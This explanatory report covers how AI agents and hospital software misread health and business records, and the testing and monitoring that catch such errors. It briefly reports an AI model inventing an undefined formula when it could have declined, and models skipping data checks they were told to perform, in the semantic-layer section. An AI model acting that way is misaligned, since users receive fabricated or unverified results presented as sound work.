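These requirements exclude lucky guesses, but some correct answers also fail them. In a separate test, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the relevant records and the full rules. It labelled all 384 cases correctly but met the citation requirement in only 56, because it didn't cite the record of the visit in the others.

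### One sentence about completed visits

FHIR Release 4 marks completed visits as "finished". Cuturrufo and colleagues tested the effect of telling an agent this by giving a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 3,600 tasks in which it first had to find a completed visit. Luna did each task twice, once with the ordinary wording and once with an added sentence giving the correct status. The sentence raised strict success from 40.7% to 51.3%.

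In 900 of these tasks, the correct label for the main claim was "insufficient evidence". Here the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. The reason becomes clear when the tasks are split by whether Luna found the visit:

| | Correct label when Luna found the visit | Correct label when it did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 208 of 661 | 235 of 239 | 443 of 900 |
| With the added sentence | 264 of 900 | No such cases | 264 of 900 |

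When Luna could not find the visit, it nearly always answered "insufficient evidence". That was correct only by accident, because Luna had not seen the relevant records. With the added sentence, it found every visit but then had to interpret the records, and it answered incorrectly about 70% of the time. Its most common new errors were accepting diagnoses or test results that did not count as evidence under the benchmark's rules.

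The sentence does not seem to have made Luna worse at interpreting records. In the 661 tasks where it found the visit both times, the share of correct labels fell by only 1.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Luna already had trouble interpreting records, but its failed searches had made this harder to see.

Still, the change could matter to a patient. A clinician will probably look further if told the evidence is insufficient, but has no reason to if the agent wrongly answers "supported". Fixing an agent's search without fixing its interpretation could therefore make it more dangerous, even as its overall score improves.

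The researchers repeated the comparison with other models and other synthetic patients. The groups of patients differed, so the changes are more informative than the levels:

| Model | Strict success, ordinary wording | Strict success, added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, main study | 40.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.9% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 14.6% |
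| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.9% | 10.3% |

Terra gained far more than Luna, but it too gave fewer correct "insufficient evidence" labels. The changes for the last three models were within the margin of error. Qwen had found the visit in 99.5% of tasks without the sentence, so it had little room to improve.

### Incomplete notes and complete rules

To test whether other definitions help, Cuturrufo and colleagues wrote four 110-character notes on visits, diagnoses, vaccinations and test results. They compared each with a true but irrelevant note of the same length, so that a longer prompt could not explain the difference. The relevant notes raised strict success by 6.8 points on average.

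The note on test results had the opposite effect, lowering strict success by 2.3 points for Luna and 8.6 for Terra. With only 32 patients, both drops could be chance, but the labels the models chose suggest a real problem. The note listed the statuses that allow a usable result, but left out the requirement for a value and any rule for cancelled or conflicting results. With this note, Luna wrongly answered "supported" in 15 of 32 cases with missing evidence, up from 3. Terra did so in 18 of 32 cases with conflicting evidence, up from 7. Perhaps the models treated the incomplete rule as complete.

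Complete rules worked much better. A separate test used the charts of 74 real, de-identified patients from the Boston hospital data, edited to create the four evidence states. Luna and Terra were always told which searches and citations would count. When they also received the full rules for interpreting each status, strict success rose from 62.7% to 97.1% for Luna and from 62.5% to 99.2% for Terra. The two models together recognised missing evidence in 1 of 296 attempts without the rules and in every attempt with them.

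The agent achieved these high scores with a prompt that contained the same rules the researchers used for marking. Cuturrufo and colleagues describe the result as adherence to supplied rules, not as evidence that an agent can move from one institution to another. All the charts came from one hospital's data, converted to FHIR in one way. If another hospital used a status differently, an agent that followed the rules perfectly would consistently misread that hospital's records.

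Two clinicians independently labelled 24 selected cases. One matched the benchmark's label in all 24 and the other in 22, so the rules seem clinically reasonable, at least for cases like these. The questions have a fixed style and the four evidence states are equally common, so the scores do not estimate how often an agent would make mistakes in a working hospital.

### Semantic layers

Companies that let AI models query their business data have a similar problem, and many use a semantic layer, a maintained set of definitions that sits between the model and the raw database. An entry might define "revenue" as online sales without cancelled orders and name the column that holds it. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), the layer can also control which tables may be joined and who may see which rows.

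In the strict form, an agent must query through the layer. It writes its request in the defined terms, and software translates the request into a database query or returns an error if a term is not defined. In the looser form, the layer is a document that the agent reads and can ignore.

#### A document the agent reads

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested the looser form with 99 questions about a retailer's database. Three models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly when they saw only column names and types. With a document of about 9,000 characters, written by an analyst who knew the data, they scored between 67.7% and 68.7%. Both authors work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, but they published their questions and results.

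Several of the errors the document prevented came from differences in meaning. The inventory table, for example, held a new count of the total stock for each day. Models without the document often added up the daily counts and reported about a thousand times the real stock. They also calculated "last quarter" from today's date and found no sales, because the data ended in 2009.

Most of the remaining errors involved calculations that the document did not define. Rumiantsau and Fokeev conclude that the document's effect is "bounded by its quality and coverage".

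#### A layer the agent must use

Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, built an agent that may not inspect the raw database's structure. It works as follows:

1. The agent reads the descriptions of the terms that seem relevant to the question.
2. It writes a short request using those terms.
3. Software converts the request into a database query and shows the agent the query and the first five rows of the result.
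4. The agent repeats this until it has the pieces it needs, then combines them into a final query. It may use only tables that appeared in the converted queries.

The agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, answered 515 of 547 questions correctly, or 94%. Earlier systems without such a layer scored between 2% and 31%, but they used older models and lacked the knowledge people had written into it. On the 18 questions about databases native to Snowflake, a data-storage service, the agent got only 10 right. Kim and colleagues, two of whom work for the company behind the system, attribute the remaining failures mainly to differences between database systems and to less developed definitions.

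They also warn that definitions can be fitted too closely to a test. If an engineer improves a description every time the agent fails a question, the description may end up containing the answer. The score then rises without the agent getting better at new questions.

#### Definitions with and without checks

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) compared an agent that received only definitions with one whose queries also had to pass automatic checks. If a query failed, the second agent had to correct it or decline to answer.

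| | Definitions only | Fuller rules and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values, synthetic company data | 50% | 95% |
| Correct values, US vehicle-safety data | 68% | 100% |
| Broke access rules, synthetic company data | 35% | 0% |
| Broke access rules, US vehicle-safety data | 33% | 0% |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the checks. The agent in the first column received neither the access rules nor the conventions for interpreting dates. On the synthetic data, the checks led to a correction on only 9 of 82 questions, so most of the improvement in accuracy probably came from the extra information.

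Unlike instructions, the checks can guarantee that queries follow access rules. No query broke one with any of the four models tested, including a weak model that answered only a quarter of a harder set of questions correctly. But the checks could not enforce good judgement. When Pillai asked for a year-over-year change that the layer did not define, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula in all three runs instead of declining. The full system also used about five times as much text as an agent with no layer.

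### When a definition replaces a look at the data

Definitions help some agents much more than others. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks involving files, databases, documents and the web. A semantic layer raised accuracy by 4.6 points for the two models that often gave up. For the three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average change was −0.4 points.

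That average is small, but the layer changed when models used tools. With it, Opus stopped using tools in 73 tasks where it had used them before, and started using them in only 11. In the tasks where the strongest models stopped looking at the data, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

The definitions themselves were rarely at fault. Sourati and colleagues examined 100 answers from these models that had been right without the layer and wrong with it. The layer had misled the model in 2 cases, and the model had stopped checking in 25. In one set of tasks, the layer correctly described each row of a water-quality file as holding one count of bacteria. Although instructed to verify every entry, Opus and Sonnet read only the column with that count. Without the layer, they had looked at the headings and found other columns they needed.

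If a hospital agent's definitions list a laboratory's D-dimer unit as ng/mL FEU, the agent may stop reading the unit on each result and fail to notice when the laboratory switches to mg/L.

How the agent receives the definitions may also matter. *EvoOntology* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting a whole semantic layer into the prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score on questions about company filings from 72.5% to 57.5%. In another version, agents looked up individual entries as needed, and software revised the entries after studying earlier attempts. Across six models, this version scored an average of 17.8 points higher than using no layer. Because it added both lookup and revision, comparing it with the prompt version does not separate the benefit of one from that of the other.

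### Refusing to join fields of different origin

A database can also prevent one kind of misreading without written descriptions of every field. *DataJoint 2.0* (Yatsenko and Nguyen, 2026) describes software for laboratory data that has a rule for when two tables can be combined.

Suppose two tables each have a column called "session_id", which numbers brain recordings in one and staff training sessions in the other. A program that matches columns by name will pair recording 12 with training session 12 and return a table that looks valid but is meaningless. DataJoint instead traces each column through the declared links between tables to where its values originated. If the two columns have a common origin, it joins them. Otherwise it stops with an error, and the user or agent has to state how the fields relate.

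The rule would also stop an agent from merging the records of patients from two hospitals just because their patient numbers match, if those numbers entered the database through separate tables.

But the rule works only where someone has declared the links inside one system. If an interface merges the two hospitals' numbers into one column before import, DataJoint treats them as having a single origin. Values with the same origin can also have different units, so the rule would not catch a misread D-dimer result. Yatsenko and Nguyen, who work for the company that develops the software, give no figures for how many errors the rule prevents.

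### Who writes the definitions

In most of these tests, the definitions covered a fixed set of data that their writer could inspect. LinkedIn, by contrast, maintains definitions for a working system with millions of tables. According to Dave and colleagues, correct or nearly correct answers rose from about 9% to 48% when its agents received the full collection of descriptions, past queries and staff notes. LinkedIn updates some parts of this collection continuously and others weekly. It owns the databases, so it can see how employees use them and ask what a column means.

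A hospital that receives records from outside has no such access. Suppose it exchanges data with 300 sources and its agent relies on 50 fields from each. That makes 15,000 definitions, and if 5% change in a year, the hospital has to make 750 corrections, or about three every working day. These numbers are invented, but the work grows with every source, and the hospital has to learn that a definition has changed before it can correct it.

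AI models can write many of the entries. In one of Sourati and colleagues' tests, definitions written by a small, 3-billion-parameter model raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points, compared with 14.7 for definitions written by GPT-5.5. *DBAutoDoc* (2026), which describes an automatic database documentation system, recommends that experts review the output before anyone uses it in safety-critical work. A model that has only the data cannot supply facts missing from it, such as the type of unit that an interface dropped. Design documents might contain those facts, but *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) notes that the diagrams explaining a database's structure are rarely available in practice.

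The source's staff are best placed to write the definitions, but they have little reason to, since they already read their records correctly. The receiving hospital needs the definitions but lacks the staff's knowledge of the records. It could revise its definitions after each failure, as Chong and colleagues' software does, but that software scores its revisions on questions with known answers, and a hospital rarely has such answers for outside records.

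A correct definition can become wrong when the data standard changes. The sentence that helped Luna holds for Release 4 of FHIR but not for Release 5. After an upgrade, an agent still following it would find no completed visits and could confidently report that the chart contains insufficient evidence.

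## Testing at the receiving end, rejecting unclear values, and monitoring

A hospital may not learn that a definition is out of date until somebody misreads a record. It can look for misreadings directly by testing what the receiving program shows, holding back values it cannot interpret, checking whether results are plausible, and watching for changes in how its software behaves.

### Testing with known patients

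An end-to-end test compares what the receiving user or program gets with what the source recorded. A tester might create a fictional patient at one hospital with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, a stopped prescription and a penicillin allergy. After sending the record to a second hospital, the tester checks all three facts on the screen a doctor would use there, then orders penicillin to see whether a warning appears. VA OIG found that the VA's test plan omitted this kind of check on the data's accuracy at the older sites.

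*Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* followed nine laboratory tests from the instrument, through the laboratory's software and the sending EHR, to the receiving EHR. The type of sample was consistently missing, and units and reference ranges were inconsistent, but none of these problems would stop a message from arriving.

Live systems can have different settings from test systems, so a connection needs testing again after launch. eHealth Exchange's *VA HIE content testing process* (2015) included this step for outside partners. A partner whose records failed the first test had to fix the problems and retake the test. Once the partner passed, both sides moved the software into live use and validated it there.

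The choice of test patients also matters. The VA's wrong drug numbers arose only when its mail-order pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together, so a test using an invented patient with one prescription would have missed them. Random samples of real records can reveal faults that no tester anticipated, but they have to be large. If a fault affects a share *f* of records, a sample of *n* records misses it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a fault in 1% of records, the chance of missing it is about 60% with 50 records and 5% with 300.

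Later changes can also break something that passed testing. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, recommend testing alerts in the live system after any change to them and after every major software upgrade. They also recommend testing alerts that nobody meant to change and having someone other than the builder do the testing.

To test an agent, the tester would compare its final answer or order with the source record, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. A single pass is weak evidence, since GPT-5.4 often answered the same question from Qiao and colleagues correctly on one attempt and failed it on another. Benchmarks such as PatientFlowSynth already compare agents' answers with known facts, but they use prepared datasets, so a good score provides little information about a particular hospital's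 interfaces.

### Holding back unknown codes and units

If a result's code or unit has not been mapped, the receiving system can hold the result in a queue, unfiled, until a specialist finds out what the sender meant and adds an entry to the mapping table.

*Embracing change in a health information exchange* (Vreeman, Stark and colleagues, 2008) reports how much mapping of laboratory and radiology terms this involved at the Indiana Network for Patient Care, a regional exchange. After the initial connections, the exchange added another 9,909 terms, half as many as it had needed at the start, and the rate at which institutions added new terms had not slowed much. Unknown terms were more frequent than problems with units. These counts measure the workload, not how many misreadings the exchange prevented.

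Some systems let a message through even when they cannot interpret part of it. Vaccination registries and the software that feeds them provide three examples:

- STC's *PHC-Hub 4.17.3 User Guide* describes a setting for unreadable vaccination dates. If a registry chooses "error", the software rejects the message. If it chooses "warn" or "ignore", the software raises a warning, changes the date to a valid one and passes it on.
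- A notice to senders, AIRA's *Data exchange list of most common errors*, explains that the registry saves the record but leaves fields with invalid values blank.
- The New Mexico Department of Health lists a rule for relatives whose relationship to the patient is missing. The registry changes the relationship to "Other".

The changed date is the most dangerous of these, because it looks like something a nurse recorded. The blank is safer, but a later reader can't tell whether the sender left the field empty or filled it with something the registry couldn't read. Rejecting the whole message avoids both problems but can make a vaccinated child look unvaccinated. A reasonable compromise for hospitals is to show clinicians the original text, marked as unmapped, and keep it out of calculations and alerts.

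None of these checks would catch a familiar code whose meaning has changed. If a laboratory switches from one type of D-dimer unit to the other but keeps the same code and "ng/mL" label, the receiving system files the result as usual. *LOINC® Maintenance*, a checklist for laboratory staff, includes telling whoever handles the mappings about any change to a test's units, method or sample requirements. That works within one organisation, but a hospital elsewhere that receives the results may never hear of the change.

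#### Refusal by an agent

An agent could refuse to act on a value that has no unit, date or source. This check is probably more reliable when built into the tool that fetches records than when given to the model as an instruction. If the tool withholds a creatinine result with no unit, the model cannot guess the unit from the number alone.

Pillai's experiment on business data supports this approach, because its automatic checks enforced access rules even when the model was weak. Qiao and colleagues tested refusals on hospital charts but left the records unchanged, so their tests do not show whether a model would stop on its own at a creatinine of 1.2 with no unit.

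Refusing can also do harm. Suppose *p* is the chance that the agent has misread the value, *H* is the harm from acting on a misreading, and *D* is the harm from waiting. Refusal is better when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. For a routine prescription renewal, waiting may mean only a phone call to the laboratory. In an emergency, waiting could be worse than risking a misreading, so the agent should immediately give a doctor the value and explain what is missing.

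### Plausible ranges and earlier values

A range check flags values that a patient is very unlikely to have. Suppose a hospital accepts creatinine results from 0.2 to 20 mg/dL (these limits are invented). If a laboratory reports 106 µmol/L and the receiving system reads it as 106 mg/dL, the check flags it. But the check misses an error that doubles a result of 1.2 mg/dL to 2.4 or halves it to 0.6.

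The range has to be wide to include both healthy and very sick patients. A range of 0.2 to 20 spans a factor of 100, or about 6.6 doublings, and a twofold error moves a value by only one doubling. If each doubling contains an equal share of the results, the proportion of errors that pass is 1 − log *k* / log *R*, where *k* is the factor by which a value is wrong and *R* is the highest accepted value divided by the lowest. When *k* is larger than *R*, none pass.

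| Size of the error | Example | Errors that pass when *R* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | The two types of D-dimer unit | 85% |
| 18 times | Glucose in mmol/L and mg/dL | 37% |
| 88.4 times | Creatinine in µmol/L and mg/dL | 3% |
| 1,000 times | Nanograms and micrograms | 0% |

Most people's creatinine is near the bottom of the range, so a doubled result would pass even more often than the table suggests, since the table spreads results evenly. The hospital could narrow the range, but then it would flag more patients whose kidneys really are failing.

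Comparing a result with the same patient's earlier values allows a tighter limit. If someone's last three creatinine results were 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2, a jump to 2.4 stands out. The jump could be real, so the software can only flag it for review. The comparison doesn't help with a new patient, or if every earlier value had the same error.

A real change can also hide a unit error. Suppose a patient's D-dimer rises from 400 to 800 ng/mL FEU because of a clot, but the second laboratory reports the result in D-dimer units, as 400 ng/mL. The software compares 400 with 400 and finds no change.

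More elaborate software looks for values that are unusual compared with the rest of the data. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites work by Estiri and colleagues that used clustering to identify implausible values. Clustering removes the need to set limits by hand, but it can miss a result that is wrong by a factor of two, because such a result often looks like another patient's correct result.

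Comparing fields in a record can reveal errors that a range check would miss. Under New Mexico's rules, a vaccination cannot come before the patient's birth, and the vaccine has to match its manufacturer. A vaccination marked "complete" conflicts with a reason for refusal, so this comparison could help the registry detect some refused vaccines reported as given, but only if the sender includes the reason.

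An agent's tools could run all these checks in ordinary code and return any warning with the value. The agent could then look for other evidence, such as a second kidney test from the same day. To test this, researchers could double some results in a chart and count how often the agent questions them before acting.

### Watching how often alerts appear

A faulty mapping can change how often software takes an action, even if each value looks normal. Wright and colleagues investigated four such changes in alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had written its own EHR.

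#### The missing thyroid reminders

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often affects the thyroid. The hospital's EHR therefore reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

In November 2009 the EHR's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. Patients who started it later got no reminders, but none of them would have been due for one in the first year. The number of reminders then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug.

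Adam Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the EHR to researchers who were comparing products. He opened the charts of several test patients who should have had the reminder, and it did not appear. The hospital corrected the fault the next day. If he had used a test patient entered before November 2009, the reminder would presumably have appeared and he would not have noticed the fault.

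Wright and colleagues estimated how many reminders were missing by fitting a trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, but only 23,519 appeared, so 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected was probably smaller, because one patient can have the same reminder several times.

#### Extra alerts and missing alerts

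The team then graphed all 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had been faulty for 850 days, and an estimated 176,708 reminders were missing. Someone had apparently added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status by accident, without specifying which values should match, so no child met them.

The other two faults produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, one chart recommended a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. In the other case, a database that grouped drugs into classes restarted and began reporting that the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin, was empty. The EHR therefore recommended antiplatelet drugs for heart patients who were already taking them, producing 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days.

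Users reported both surges almost immediately, but the missing thyroid and lead reminders went unnoticed for more than a year. Complaints are a poor way to detect missing reminders, since a doctor who doesn't get one usually has no reason to expect it.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospital software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 18 said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, while only six had found any by reviewing their alerts' performance. The survey shows that other hospitals have these faults, but its sample was too small and unrepresentative to show how common they are. Wright, Ai and colleagues later found, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), that code updates caused recurring problems across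 organisations and record systems.

#### How well statistics find the breaks

A control chart is a graph with limits for normal variation. If an alert appears *c* times in an average month, the usual limits are *c* ± 3√*c*, or 70 to 130 for an alert that averages 100. The chart can also flag subtler patterns, such as eight months in a row below the average.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, applied this method to five years of alerts at Oregon Health and Science University, which uses Epic. One researcher looked through graphs of 226 alerts and found 21 with suspicious changes. The team confirmed that four were malfunctions, found legitimate explanations for eight and could not classify the other nine. Neither the analysts nor the users had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

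Two of the malfunctions involved changed records. One alert was meant to guide doctors who ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin, but it recognised only a dummy entry for the drug. When pharmacy staff added the real entry to the list, doctors chose it instead, and the alert almost stopped appearing. Another alert applied to a cancer clinic whose entry in the EHR was no longer active.

The charts were suitable for 154 of the alerts. They flagged 18 of the 19 that had looked suspicious to the researcher, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 others, so only 29% of the flagged alerts had looked suspicious. Both percentages measure agreement with the researcher's judgment rather than detection of confirmed malfunctions, because the team did not have the resources to investigate every alert. Some of the 44 may have been faulty too.

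Three of the four confirmed malfunctions showed up on the charts. The researcher found the fourth by eye, noticing that a flu vaccination alert lacked its usual winter peak in two seasons. Staff turned the alert off after each flu season and had forgotten to turn it back on.

At a rate of four malfunctions in 8,300 months of alert activity, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about 1.2 malfunctions a year. The true rate could be higher, since some of the nine unclassified changes were probably malfunctions too.

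Gradual declines are harder to find than sudden breaks. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tried six methods on four alerts with known faults. Five detected the fault in the lead reminder, but Ray and colleagues credit only the sixth, E-Divisive with Median, with detecting the fault in the thyroid reminder. A hospital that did not already know about the faults might therefore need several methods, each with its own false alarms.

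Adding up small shortfalls can catch a gradual decline. An alert that should appear 100 times a month but appears 95 times stays well within the limits of 70 to 130, yet after a year it is 60 short. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* describes a system that uses this idea to compare each English GP practice with all the others. It detected changes that the researchers considered clinically important, though they had not formally assessed how useful its warnings were. Comparing hospitals in this way would miss a faulty mapping that they all shared.

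Monitoring how often an alert fires may not reveal a fault that was there from the start. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes a duplicate-drug alert that missed duplicates given by different routes. It did not warn doctors who prescribed an injected blood thinner for a patient already taking one by mouth. If the alert had always worked this way, its monthly count would have looked normal throughout.

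#### Monitoring an agent's actions

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes monitoring hospital AI models with control charts and having clinicians, engineers and the model's developer investigate alarms together. Its basic method is for models that don't change after deployment. A hospital could apply it to an agent by counting renewals, refusals and replies of "no result found" separately for each source. If one laboratory replaces its creatinine code, the agent may start reporting that many of that laboratory's patients have never had the test.

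These counts also change when a developer updates the model, so the hospital needs to record the date of every update. A sudden change on a date with no update is more likely to come from the data.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that malfunctions lead clinicians to override alerts, so a hospital can look for malfunctions by watching for a rise in overrides. If an agent acts without a clinician, the hospital loses this signal too, because there are no overrides to count.

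### Repairing the stored data

Fixing an interface protects only the records that pass through it afterwards. The thyroid reminder was easy to repair because the EHR recalculated it from each patient's chart. Once the rule accepted both 40 and 7099, the reminder returned for everyone who needed it. The VA's wrong drug numbers remained after the patch because its older hospitals relied on stored copies.

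To repair stored data, a hospital first has to find out when the fault began. This was difficult with the lead reminder because the manual change log had no entry for it and a software error had made the automatic log unreliable. Wright and colleagues had to restore backup tapes from a month before and a month after the malfunction to see what had changed. Dated copies of every mapping table would make it much easier to find when a fault began.

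The hospital then has to correct the affected values and review the decisions based on them. The design of Indiana's exchange could help with the corrections. In Tucker's *INPC pre-processor + ORU Architecture*, an engineer at the Regenstrief Institute, which runs the exchange's central system, explains that the exchange stores each message exactly as the sender sent it. A separate program for each sender then adapts the message before another program files it. Engineers can set the filing program back two months and rerun it on the stored messages.

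Tucker describes this as a way to catch up after maintenance or to start a new program. The same method could rebuild records after someone corrects a mapping, if the original messages were right. It would not have repaired the VA's data, because the numbers were already wrong when they reached the repository.

A misread value takes more work to correct when an agent has used it, because the agent may have copied it into summaries, orders and its own long-term memory. The hospital needs a log of which records the agent used for each action so that it can correct the notes and rerun the decisions. If a patient has already taken the wrong dose, someone also has to contact that patient.

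### What official guidance asks for

The main American guidance on EHR safety is a set of checklists called the SAFER Guides, which the government revised in 2025. The *SAFER Guides* page of ONC, the federal health IT office, lists a System Management guide on configuring, validating and maintaining EHR software and its connections to other systems. The revision added recommendations on AI-enabled systems. Organisations assess their own progress on a five-point scale.

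Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires clinicians to answer "yes" to a question about the guides to earn a score in one part of a payment programme, according to the American Urological Association's *New SAFER Guides Are Now Available*. Clinicians can still use the 2016 version, which lacks the new material on AI. The answers are a poor measure of safety, because clinicians report on themselves and a "yes" does not show that anyone compared transferred values with their sources.

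England has long had two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that install it. Both call for a hazard log and a written safety case, overseen by a clinician with safety training. The log could cover differences in meaning between source systems, but only if someone thinks to include them. Counting how many organisations have these documents would measure compliance but would not show how often their software misreads a record.

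## Review by clinicians, pharmacists and patients

Automatic checks miss many errors that leave a value looking normal, so hospitals still depend on people to notice them. The most organised form of this review is medication reconciliation, in which someone compares all available lists of a patient's drugs with one another and with what the patient reports taking.

### Fewer discrepancies, but not clearly fewer injuries

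*When Records Do Not Connect* (Coustasse, 2026) reports that electronic reconciliation tools reduce unintended medication discrepancies by about 45%. The figure comes from a meta-analysis, *Impact of electronic medication reconciliation interventions on medication discrepancies at hospital transitions* (Mekonnen, Abebe and colleagues, 2016), and refers to the share of drugs with a discrepancy. The tools did not significantly reduce the share of patients with at least one discrepancy or the average number of discrepancies per patient.

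Both results can be true because a patient who goes from three discrepancies to one still has a discrepancy. At one Spanish hospital, the share of drugs affected fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, while the share of patients affected fell only from 40.2% to 38.1%. The 45% figure is also less certain than it looks, because only one of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and Mekonnen and colleagues judged four of the others to have a serious risk of bias.

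Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events*, tested whether fewer discrepancies meant less harm. They randomly assigned two units in Montreal hospitals to a tool called RightRx and two to usual care, and followed 3,491 patients after discharge. RightRx works as follows:

1. When a patient is admitted, the software asks Quebec's public insurer for every drug that pharmacies supplied in the past three months. Staff check this list with the patient.
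2. The software lines up these drugs with the ones the hospital is giving, by ingredient, dose and route.
3. The doctor has to continue, change or stop every drug before the software will issue a discharge prescription, and has to give a reason for any change to the drugs the patient took at home.
4. The software faxes the prescription and the reasons to the patient's usual doctors and pharmacies.

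| Share of patients with | RightRx | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any discrepancy | 26.4% | 56.0% |
| A drug left out by mistake | 7.9% | 42.9% |
| An unintended duplicate | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| An unintended change of dose | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| An injury related to a drug within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The tool more than halved the share of patients with a discrepancy, but about as many patients were injured with it as without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds ratio for injury was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 1.48), where 1 means no difference. This is no evidence that the tool reduced injuries, but the interval is too wide to rule out a reduction.

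Part of the fall in discrepancies may also be due to better paperwork. Tamblyn and colleagues counted a missing drug as a mistake unless the chart showed that someone had stopped it, and RightRx required doctors to record their reasons.

Patients with more discrepancies were not significantly more likely to be injured. Perhaps many discrepancies do little harm, or a pharmacist or family doctor corrects them in time. Coustasse cites a model of the English health service that is consistent with this. It estimates that transferring prescriptions electronically between systems would prevent 180,000 to 913,000 medication errors a year, but only 4 to 22 deaths.

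The row on doses is probably the most relevant to differences in meaning, and the improvement there was small and not statistically significant. When two lists are side by side, a wrong dose is harder to notice than a missing drug because it leaves no gap. Comparing lists also can't reveal an error that both share. RightRx relied on a dispensing history, which can include a drug that a doctor has stopped, although such histories have identified over 40% more drugs than emergency departments' own records.

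#### Adding a pharmacist

According to Tamblyn and colleagues, programmes had reduced injuries only when a pharmacist also reviewed the drugs and followed up after discharge. A pharmacist who phones a week later can ask what the patient is actually taking, which can't be established by comparing lists.

Tamblyn and colleagues cite an estimate that pharmacists need 46 minutes per patient to reconcile medications on admission to internal medicine, and 92 minutes in geriatrics. Their hospital group admits about 40,000 patients a year. At 46 minutes each, reconciliation would take about 31,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 18 full-time pharmacists, not including follow-up.

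More recent research covers many more trials but has a similar gap. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* describes an August 2026 review of 74 randomised trials of digital tools in primary care. Medication safety "process measures" were 46% more likely to improve with these tools than in the comparison groups. These measures track how staff prescribe and monitor drugs, so an improvement in them does not establish that fewer patients were injured.

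### What patients find in their own records

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed American patients who could read their doctors' notes online. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of these patients, or about 8% of readers, considered it serious. The mistakes patients called very serious included wrong diagnoses, drugs and test results, and notes about another patient.

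Only 22% of the patients invited to the survey responded, and people who had found a mistake may have been more willing to answer. Other surveys found very different figures. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* reports 12.4% (26 of 210 patients) and cites earlier work that found 7.7%. In a national Swedish survey, half of the 3,131 respondents who had received mental health care reported an error, according to *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care*.

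These figures measure what patients believe is wrong. Some of the reports are disagreements with a doctor, and the 12.4% could not be checked against the patients' records for privacy reasons. The surveys also count all kinds of mistakes together, so they don't show how often a value had changed its meaning between systems.

Patients are good at catching errors about their own lives, as Dave deBronkart did, and most know whether they still take a tablet. Very few could tell that a laboratory had reported their D-dimer in the wrong type of unit. An agent can therefore ask "Are you still taking this?" before it renews a drug, but it can't rely on the patient to check its unit conversions.

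An error may also go uncorrected after someone finds it. In the Swedish survey, about 42% of the people who had found an error or omission did nothing about it.

### Required checks that nobody makes

Hospitals in Canada and the United States must reconcile medications to be accredited, but staff on the Montreal surgical units completed reconciliation for only 0.7% of patients before the RightRx software was introduced. With RightRx, the rate rose to 80.7%, probably in large part because the software retrieved the medication list for staff and did not issue a prescription until they had finished reconciling. The VA relied only on instructions for its manual interaction checks.

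A record that a check took place is poor evidence of what the check achieved. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) examined medication reviews in the records of patients in north-west England. The patient's medication changed within three months in 30.8% of cases where the reviewer had entered a code for "issues found", and in 30.2% of cases where the code was for "no issues". An agent that treats a recent "no issues" review as reassurance would therefore be relying on a code that predicts almost nothing about whether the patient's medication will change.

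### An AI reviewer on real NHS records

Normand and colleagues tested how well an AI could do these reviews. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the coded records of 277 patients, without the doctors' free-text notes, and asked it to identify problems and propose what to do. An experienced clinician then marked its answers.

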